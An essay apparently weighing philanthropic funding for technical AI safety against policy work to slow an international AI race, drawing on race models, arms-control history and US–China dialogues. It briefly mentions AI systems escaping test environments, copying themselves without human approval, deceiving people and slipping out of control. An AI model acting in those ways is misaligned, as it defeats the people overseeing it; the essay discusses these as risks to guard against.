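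According to Manifund, Astralis said in August 2026 that it had mobilised over $60 million that year, though not necessarily spent it, and planned to reach about $100 million. In its first 18 months it gave a little over $30 million to more than 15 grantees. Manifund names three of them, including the Simon Institute and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. The latter sounds more like ordinary governance work. Astralis doesn't publish how much goes to cooperation with China.

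The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, launched in September 2026, is the only other funder in the bulletin that lists international agreements and verification among its priorities. The investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years, or €7 million to €17 million a year. Agreements and verification are one of its six topics, so an equal split would give them €1 million to €3 million a year. However, the fund chooses grantees for who they are rather than by topic, and its past grantees include Apollo Research, a technical evaluation group.

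The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier AI companies to inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security risks such as a model escaping from a test environment. States verifying each other's AI work would also have to check a rival without stealing its secrets, so what the inspectors learned could help them.

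Grants to the organisations that do the work are much smaller. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. It describes the 2026 grant as core support. These sums aren't directly comparable with Resolution's $160 million, because Packard may not be the only donor and a meeting of scientists costs far less than a laboratory. But $150,000 might pay for one experienced employee, so another grant of that size could make a visible difference to a group of eight.

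Manifund's own donors gave even less, $12,000 in April 2025, to help start an AI governance exchange focused on China.

It is debatable whether some other grants should count as work to restrain the race. Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for Security and Technology $240,597 for work on export controls for AI chips. People disagree about whether those controls restrain a race or feed one, so some would count this grant as feeding it. CSET's $55 million is far more than any grant for dialogue described above. Muehlhauser named CSET, with the Wilson Center, among grantees that could advise governments on technology competition between great powers, but such advice can just as easily help a government win the competition as reduce it.

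Funding for arms-race policy in 2026 comes to roughly $115 million, counting all of Astralis's planned $100 million, all of GTR's $10 million and the minimum prize of $5 million. Coefficient Giving's funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is over $1 billion, about 9 times as much. The $115 million overstates policy funding, because much of Astralis's and GTR's money goes to other work.

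In another way the sum is too low, because it omits whatever Coefficient Giving's international policy team spends. If the team gave $85 million a year, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1. The sum also leaves out the Carnegie Endowment's project on international AI governance and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Carnegie and other established institutions may pay for relevant work out of general funds, which a search of AI safety grants would miss.

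### Companies, governments and other foundations

Philanthropists pay for only part of technical safety research, because AI companies fund it too. McAleese listed 90 technical safety staff at AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. He counted only teams that work on safety full-time, and one reader thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people. These researchers also use their employers' chips, which may cost more than their salaries. Company spending is therefore probably large, but companies can cut it quickly. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, then disbanded the team within a year.

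Companies also support outside researchers. Nvidia has promised five years of computing power, which it values at $250 million, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of a British government fund of over £27 million for alignment research.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* records $159 million for Britain's AI Security Institute and $74 million for ARIA, a British research agency, plus smaller sums from Canada, Australia and the United States. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But it itemises only $335 million of grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025. The paper therefore omits a lot of philanthropic money, and its conclusion may well be wrong. Still, leaving out government money would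 understate funding for technical safety by at least tens of millions of dollars a year.

Arms-race policy also has hidden resources. Foreign ministries employ diplomats who deal with AI, intelligence agencies follow rivals' progress, and national laboratories have decades of experience checking compliance with nuclear agreements. Security think tanks write about AI and China for defence departments. Nobody on McAleese's policy list represents a foreign ministry. A few dozen people in such jobs would outnumber the 26 at the Safe AI Forum, Concordia AI and the Simon Institute, though many in those jobs are presumably trying to gain an advantage for their own country.

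A wider definition of governance includes more foundations. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced more than $75 million in AI grants for 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). Recipients included a farming advice service and a UN office that got help planning centres to narrow the gap in access to AI. The Ford Foundation gave $450,000 in 2025 to a European fund for groups that want AI rules to protect democracy and human rights. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations, doesn't list technical alignment among its programme areas, according to Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a post on a commercial grants website.

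Very little of this concerns rivalry between states. Counting all of it as AI policy could make policy seem to get at least as much philanthropic money as technical safety.

### Spending on the other side

Industry spends heavily to influence the same officials. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog cited by Segerie, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (ten with Google alone), 12 with civil society and one with academics. In 2025 the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the European Union's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

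Those lobbyists deal with every digital law, so the number working on AI is smaller. Meetings about AI also cover copyright, subsidies and many other subjects, and a company that opposes a reporting rule may not care about a treaty with China. The evidence is therefore better on lobbying over domestic regulation than on lobbying over an arms race.

In the United States, the industry-backed fund Leading the Future has raised over $100 million. Green-Lowe found fewer than 56 full-time American advocates for AI governance. If each cost $250,000 a year, a made-up figure for illustration, together they would cost about $14 million a year. A proper comparison would also include the industry's ordinary lobbying budgets and the money raised by political funds that favour AI safety, and would separate lobbying on AI from the companies' lobbying on other issues.

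Being outspent doesn't by itself make the next dollar more valuable. Suppose a campaign's chance of success equals its share of all spending on an issue. If each side spends $10 million, another $1 million raises the campaign's chance from 50% to 11/21, or 52.4%. If the opponents spend $100 million instead, the same $1 million raises it from 9.1% to 11/111, or 9.9%. The gain is about a third as large, although the campaign looks far more neglected.

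Budgets alone don't decide political outcomes, and one good meeting may matter more than a month of advertisements. But a donor who cites industry's money as proof that policy work is neglected should also lower their estimate of its tractability, because opposition reduces what an extra dollar of advocacy can achieve.

### The ratio under different definitions

These counts can support almost any view of how neglected policy work is, depending on which work they include. The last column of the table converts each ratio into points on the 80,000 Hours scale, where a field with a tenth of the resources gains two points for neglectedness. A narrower definition of policy work raises its neglectedness score but should usually lower its score for importance.

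| What the ratio compares | Technical | Policy | Ratio | Advantage to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, all AI governance, 2025 (McAleese) | about 600 | about 500 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.2 points |
| Itemised grants, all AI governance, 2023 (*A Genealogy of AI Safety*) | $24.6m | $18.4m | 1.3 to 1 | 0.3 points |
| Staff, advocacy groups only, 2025 (from McAleese's list) | about 600 | 79 | 8 to 1 | 1.8 points |
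| Staff, groups mainly working between countries, 2025 (from McAleese's list) | about 600 | at least 26 | at most 23 to 1 | at most 2.7 points |
| Philanthropy, arms-race policy, 2026 | over $1bn, including security and fieldbuilding | up to $115m from three funders; Coefficient Giving's share is a gap | gap | gap |
| All spending, including companies and governments | gap | gap | gap | gap |

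## Whether competition cancels gains in technical safety

Technical safety research gets far more money than policy work on the arms race, but an extra dollar could still do more in technical research if the resulting safety gains last. A developer that learns to make its systems safer can keep its old schedule and run less risk, or it can test less, deploy sooner and run about as much risk as before. The more rivals use safety gains to move faster, the less technical research is worth and the more valuable it is to slow the race.

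Competition would have to cancel a large share of the gains from technical safety research to change a donor's ranking. If it cancels half of every gain, the research scores only about 0.6 points lower on the 80,000 Hours scale. It would have to cancel 90% to lower the score by two points.

Risk compensation means taking more risks because something has become safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a military example. The major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons because a mistake could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. If engineers make these weapons somewhat safer, governments may deploy them while they are still dangerous.

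### How far caution has to fall

Suppose a project's caution is a number between 0 and 1, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 minus that number. A project with a caution of 0.8 has a 20% chance of disaster. Researchers then find a technique that halves the risk at every level of caution. If the project keeps its caution at 0.8, its risk falls to 10%.

If the project's caution then falls by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, however, its risk is half of 40%, or 20%, and the whole gain is cancelled. For a very careful project, a drop from 0.99 to 0.98 is enough to do the same. A reckless project with a caution of 0.4 can't cancel the whole gain, because its risk was 60% without the technique and is at most 50% with it, even if the project takes no care.

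Whether rivals would really cut that far depends on what they gain by it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice, which later researchers have extended. It works as follows:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
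3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

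Safety can lower a team's score by at most 1, so skill mostly decides the race if µ, the maximum possible skill, is large. If µ is small, a team can beat a much more skilful rival by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In one case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. (They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.) If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

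With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.6, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated with the same formulas and µ still at 1.6.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 0% | 68% |
| Only its own | 47% | 29% | 73% |
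| Everyone's | 49% | 28% | 73% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, though not when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions.

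### Adding a safety technique to the model

Armstrong and colleagues didn't model improvements in safety, but they are easy to add to the case where nobody knows any team's capabilities. If the two teams start at a safety level of 0.8 and both get the technique that halves the risk, cutting corners becomes half as dangerous, while winning is worth at least as much as before. The same balance of gain and loss then leads both teams to drop their precautions entirely. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 50%, so competition more than cancels the gain in safety.

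The technique does help if the race is already reckless. With µ = 0.4, the teams start at a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. They again give up all their precautions, but they had few to give up, so the chance of disaster falls to 50%.

The result is different for a technique that makes precautions slow a team down less. Suppose that safety now lowers a team's score by only half as much. With µ = 1.6, both teams move from 0.8 to complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. In this model, donors should prefer research that lets developers be careful without losing time, because research that only makes carelessness less deadly can backfire. Most real techniques probably do some of both.

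I don't expect effects this extreme outside the model, where only fear of disaster makes a team careful. Real developers also face laws, lawsuits and customers, and they may not adjust their precautions every time the odds change.

### When small improvements backfire

Stafford and colleagues studied risk compensation directly, in a model of two states racing for a technology that could harm them both. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy safely. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing, and −1 for both states if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

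In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and deploying the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. What the states do depends on the risk of deploying the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version.
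- Below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

Suppose the risk of each full deployment starts at 18%. With the paper's settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9%. If research then cuts the risk of each full deployment to 16%, both states stop holding back, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Even halving the original risk, to 9%, only returns the chance of disaster to roughly 9%. Any further reduction is a net gain, because the states have no restraint left to abandon.

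These figures are for the least dangerous equilibrium the states could settle on, so real rivals could end up in a more dangerous one. The main result holds under several changes to the model, such as adding more states or making a disaster harm only the state that causes it.

In this model, reducing enmity between states never makes the race more dangerous, which supports work on better relations. But less hostile states are already more cautious, so a safety improvement has to be larger before it helps. States in a bitter race may already be deploying their most dangerous systems, in which case making those systems safer helps. Fierce competition therefore tends to make technical safety research more useful in this model.

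Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it removes most of the danger, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. A donor could similarly favour research that might solve a problem over research that would only slightly reduce it, though it is hard to know in advance which is which.

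### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to the contest. Two states again trade safety for performance, but better performance only raises a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 after safety levels are subtracted wins about 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 5 and 98% at 20.

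When luck mostly decides a race, cutting corners on safety does little to help a state win, so states stay careful. The danger usually rises as luck matters less. How long safety gains last therefore depends partly on how much a lead in AI matters. If a lead of a few months decides very little, as Arbel and Tokson think, rivals have less reason to use safety improvements to move faster. They have strong reason to do so if AI systems start improving themselves quickly and a short lead becomes permanent.

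Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. With this public information, some states find that they are too far apart to bother racing, while others find that they are closely matched and cut corners on safety. In the main simulation, public information is safer than private information, where each state knows only its own capability, up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above that. Private information is never safer than no information.

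Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it had a close rival in space, and it sped up its own programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

The model leaves out agreements, and it assumes that safety always reduces performance at the same rate. In one extension, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, which seems closer to AI, where several developers deploy systems at once. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets less of the benefit from its own investment.

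### Research that needs time to work

Racing can also make safety research less useful without anyone deciding to take more risks. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this research tests whether a system is dangerous. A finding of danger helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer in a race may not be able to. The same is true of oversight methods that catch a system misbehaving, and of control methods that work only up to a certain capability level.

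One argument is that a race leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Competition also pulls people and computing power away from safety.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that faster progress gives safety researchers better models to study and work with. But a race also shortens the time researchers have with those models. Their argument is strongest against funding tests for dangerous abilities when nobody will act on the results, and much weaker against funding a training method that a developer can use without slowing down.

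Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effects of more safety work and a slower race. In the model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race freely, they take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1%. If they keep racing but have to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

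Gan's numbers strongly favor slowing down, but he calls them illustrative and took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He also assumes steeply diminishing returns to safety research. By his formula, five times as much computing power makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. His comparison doesn't cover better ideas, which could do more than extra computing power, or how much a donor would have to spend to bring about a common rule.

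### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* sets out their view with these payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, to reflect the dangers. Racing is still each side's best choice, so they also need to argue that a state can influence whether its rival races.

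Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think this is the wrong game. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Racing would then carry the dangers that Rendall and colleagues also describe, a rival's attack and a home-grown dictatorship, as well as the risk of losing control of a system stronger than any army. A state that takes these dangers seriously would rather that nobody raced, even if it expected to win. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma:

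| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Now A should hold back if B does, and race only if B races. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, so the problem is whether each trusts the other to hold back. If p is the chance that B holds back, A expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

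The 11% depends on the payoffs they chose, though. They score holding back alone at 0, barely worse than the 1 for a race. For states that care most about survival, holding back while a rival races should be much worse than a race. If it scored −10, A would need to be about 58% sure that B would hold back. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but escaping it would take much better verification.

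In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold off if verification brought China's chance below 10%. But if safety research first cut the risk of losing control to 5%, verification would have to bring China's chance below 5%. The research would make building safer but restraint harder to arrange. It wouldn't remove the other two dangers, war and the concentration of power, which might still be enough to keep states from racing.

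### What AI companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it expects to have in place as its models become more capable. The new version dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to *Transformer*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model that, when capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead.

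But between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after incidents involving their AI agents. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. So competition hasn't made it impossible for a leading company to pause training.

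The pauses are weaker evidence than they look. They followed embarrassing failures, which gave the companies legal and commercial reasons to stop. Two leading rivals also paused around the same time, so neither risked falling far behind the other. Pausing after an accident is easier than pausing in response to a warning, and much safety research is meant to make the second kind of pause possible.

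None of this shows how companies change their behavior after adopting a new safety method. To find out, someone would have to track how long developers test their models before and after adopting one, and whether they then release more dangerous systems.

Gan's model suggests that when one company pauses alone, it helps only a little. If the company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects that the audits could reduce risk but that the race would continue at the same speed.

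### From companies to states

Enmity is probably higher between states than between companies because states have more to fear from losing. A company that comes second loses customers, while a government may expect to lose its independence. There is also no court above states that could make them all be careful at once. If Anthropic won't promise to pause when it has no lead, a government is unlikely to make that promise to a military rival.

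The company pauses are weaker evidence about how states would behave. Companies paused after incidents that became public, whereas a government could classify an accident and carry on. But states can restrain each other in ways that companies can't, including through treaties and inspections, and there are fewer states than companies in the race. The evidence from autonomous weapons is at least about states, and the major powers have held back on those weapons without a treaty requiring them to.

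There is also some evidence from individuals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Stafford and colleagues expect the same of a state that is behind but still close enough to win, provided enmity is high. Governments may behave differently from people playing a game, but a donor who funds safety research should probably worry more about whether the laggard will use it than whether the leader will.

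For states, the effect of better safety methods depends largely on how hostile the race already is. If the US and China are both going as fast as they can, they have little caution left to give up, and better methods should mostly reduce the danger. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing to AGI, states still have a lot of restraint to lose, and a cautious government could decide after a modest safety advance that the technology is safe enough to race for.

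## Whether policy work can change an arms race

If states are still showing some restraint, policy work might help them keep it. Rival governments negotiated over nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, while outside experts tried to influence them. That history isn't encouraging, but it suggests experts may have more influence than sceptics usually think.

### What treaties have stopped

Ted Greenwood, who studied how arms control affects military technology, wrote in 1986 that "in no case" had an agreement held back a technology that the United States wanted when it signed and could have developed while the agreement lasted. Tomasik quotes him in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay as evidence that arms control has changed little. Greenwood allowed one possible exception, which was that the SALT II treaty may have limited some Soviet programmes by capping the number of MIRVs, warheads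 that travel on one missile and strike separate targets. He later called the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles, arguably more significant, but even that treaty ended one use of a known technology rather than stopping a new one.

Other accounts mostly fit his conclusion. Scoville (1977) describes two treaties that were easy to sign. They banned weapons of mass destruction from outer space and the seabed, where no country planned to put any. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited each superpower's long-range missiles, but according to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the totals matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control. The SALT treaties also left both sides room to expand. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* dates the first real cuts to the INF and START treaties and gives most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev,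 who was ending the Cold War.

But Greenwood's test misses the main way experts could matter. Suppose they persuade officials that a weapon would make the country less safe, and the officials then give it up in a treaty. The treaty fails the test because the government no longer wants the weapon by the time it signs, although the experts have changed the arms race. Even a treaty about unwanted weapons can have some effect. Scoville thought the Outer Space Treaty ended the fanciful weapon designs that almost every aerospace group was proposing in the mid-1960s.

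Tomasik also counts the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers as successes. These bans show that states can give up whole classes of weapon. However, a government could give up blinding lasers without fearing that a rival would use them to dominate it, while many officials fear that a rival could use AI to do so.

The history of MIRVs should caution donors who see verification as the main obstacle to arms agreements. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted an agreement because the United States couldn't afford a faster race. But they also hoped that MIRVs would restore American nuclear superiority, so they let their development continue. According to *Diverting the Arms Race*, they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own MIRVs, which gave the Soviets a chance to overtake the United States. Arms Control Wonk (2016) argues that the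 two countries could have monitored a ban on further MIRV flight tests without inspecting each other's sites. Such a ban would have been politically difficult, and the two countries never agreed to one.

This supports Segerie's view that political will can be scarcer than ways of checking. It also suggests that a good forecast of the Soviet programme might have influenced Nixon and Kissinger more than a warning about the dangers of nuclear war, because they were looking for an advantage.

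### Experts and the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better example of outside experts' influence. It banned nationwide missile defences, which left both superpowers open to retaliation and gave each a strong reason not to strike first. The idea that a missile defence makes a country less safe is counterintuitive, so somebody had to come up with it and persuade two governments of it.

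*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits a loose network of American scientists and strategists with working out the theory behind the treaty. The American government adopted the theory for its negotiations, and it spread to the Soviet Union before the treaty put it into practice. One member of the network, Jerome Wiesner, had been staff director of a government study on protecting the country from nuclear attack. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union kept matching American efforts.

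Supporters of unofficial diplomacy often give some of the credit for the treaty to the Pugwash conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. Adler's account only partly supports them. He contrasts his study with research on international networks of experts and says the treaty grew from ideas that Americans developed at home and their government then selected. Pugwash may have helped carry those ideas to Moscow, a smaller role than originating them. Many of the experts Adler describes also advised the president or worked at RAND, so their success is weak evidence of what a private grant can achieve.

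According to a less flattering explanation of the treaty, in an article in War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union was making rapid progress on missile defence in the late 1960s, while Congress would not fund a comparable American system. The treaty let the United States slow the competition until conditions suited it better. On this account, the treaty is consistent with Greenwood's rule, because the government gave up something it couldn't have built anyway. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) takes a middle position, that the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once.

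The two explanations are compatible. Congress must have had reasons for refusing the money, and critics of missile defence may have supplied some of them. Adler shows that the experts' theory came first and that the treaty embodied it. To prove that the experts changed the outcome, he would also have to show that Nixon, facing the same Congress, would not have wanted the treaty without them.

Philanthropists also like to cite the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid from 1991 onwards to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had funded experts who studied the problem beforehand and briefed senators. Their preparation plausibly helped Congress act quickly, although senators could see the danger for themselves. But the United States only had to spend money on a former rival's weapons, not give up its own. The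 programme is therefore better evidence that a foundation can help get Congress to act in a crisis than that it can slow an arms race.

### A bargain that enforces itself

An agreement between great powers lasts only while each side does better by keeping it. Stafford and Trager (2022) study one such agreement in their preliminary paper *The IAEA Solution*. The laggard in a technology race stops pursuing the most powerful technology, and in return the leader shares less advanced discoveries.

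In the model, two states decide in each period whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Eventually one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. The winner then gains something in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss.

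Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both return to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research. There are also fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

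Whether both sides accept depends on how far apart they are. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research costs 1 per period and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period, which the states split equally once both have it. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing it costs 4. The results are as follows:

- If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses, because it has a good chance of winning.
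- If it is two behind, both sides accept.
- If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses.

A comfortable leader refuses to share because it gains more from withholding a discovery than it loses to the laggard's accidents. By withholding one discovery, it keeps the laggard's half-share of 0.45 per period. Stafford and Trager discount each later period by 5%, so a permanent income starting next period is worth 19 times its per-period amount, or about 8.6 here. The laggard would go back to research and learn at about the same rate as before, but accidents from its experiments would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period, or at most about 4.8 in total. Only the fear of being overtaken could make sharing worthwhile for the leader, and that fear fades as the gap grows.

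Higher stakes therefore make this bargain easier. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader in this example refuses at every gap. A higher everyday value of AI makes the bargain harder. A distant laggard may give up the race without any deal if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but no deal is possible at any gap if they are worth a great deal. AI already earns companies a lot of money, which is a bad sign for the bargain.

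Paying the laggard in cash instead of technology sometimes works, but it can fail where sharing technology would succeed. A laggard that takes cash falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this won't agree to the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

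Stafford and Trager also find that the bargain can hold when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard can't see whether the leader is hiding discoveries. They don't test both conditions together. In general, they expect information about a rival's behaviour to help, because a state can only punish cheating it can see. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, but their model had no agreements to enforce.

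One historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons technology. Many of those countries objected that the superpowers could keep their bombs while everyone else got nothing. The superpowers then added promises of help with civilian nuclear power, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. About 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

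It is uncertain how much of that restraint came from the bargain. Some countries already had an ally's nuclear protection. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, though one of those studies also finds that countries in the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. The historian Dane Swango denies that the US government saw the treaty as a trade, pointing out that it also shared nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside.

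The treaty is an awkward precedent for the United States and China because it mostly restrained weaker countries, while the superpowers kept their arsenals. Stafford and Trager point out that a minor power under an ally's protection can take risks that a major power would not. China would have to let the United States, its main rival, reach transformative AI first and then trust it. The model also leaves out war, sabotage and the possibility that the leader's own system might escape control. The bargain would let one state develop AI as fast as it liked, whereas Plan A involves a joint delay.

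### Unofficial talks on AI

Track 2 dialogues are the closest modern equivalent of Pugwash. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started one on AI and national security in October 2019. It has brought together nearly 40 experts over twelve rounds, according to Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Private foundations pay for it, and it has continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026.

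The International Dialogues on AI Safety, held five times since October 2023, are more technical. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. A later meeting in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Researchers also cooperate outside these meetings. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a shared list of priorities for safety research.

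Li, a recent graduate in international relations, admires this work but thinks its results rarely reach policymakers. In Washington, the experts who attend the dialogues rarely mix with those who brief Congress on competition with China. Li considers the glossary more precise than anything the American government has produced on AI terms, but there is no procedure for passing its definitions to the government's standards agency. Chinese participants work closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes Western colleagues wonder whether they are speaking for themselves.

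Li also writes that the scientists at the safety dialogues advise their governments. If so, the results have at least one route to officials, but evidence that officials act on them is still missing. The long life of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue doesn't supply it. Li explains that the dialogue lasted because it never needed political sponsorship, unlike cooperation on climate. It could therefore have continued even if officials ignored it.

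In the China Focus essay, Li suggests inexpensive remedies, including official contacts between the dialogues and standards bodies, regular briefings for policymakers, and hiring participants into government. An example of such a hire is Jade Leung, who worked at GovAI in Oxford and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. A donor who accepts Li's diagnosis should probably fund staff to follow up with officials after one meeting before funding another.

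Li expected little from the governments themselves, and thought Washington and Beijing might not set up any framework for AI cooperation while Donald Trump was president. They announced one in September 2026. Li follows these dialogues closely and didn't predict the announcement, which is a small reason to doubt that the dialogues led to it.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, a public letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" called for slowing AI development. Dario Amodei made a similar call on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators even if other companies did not, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

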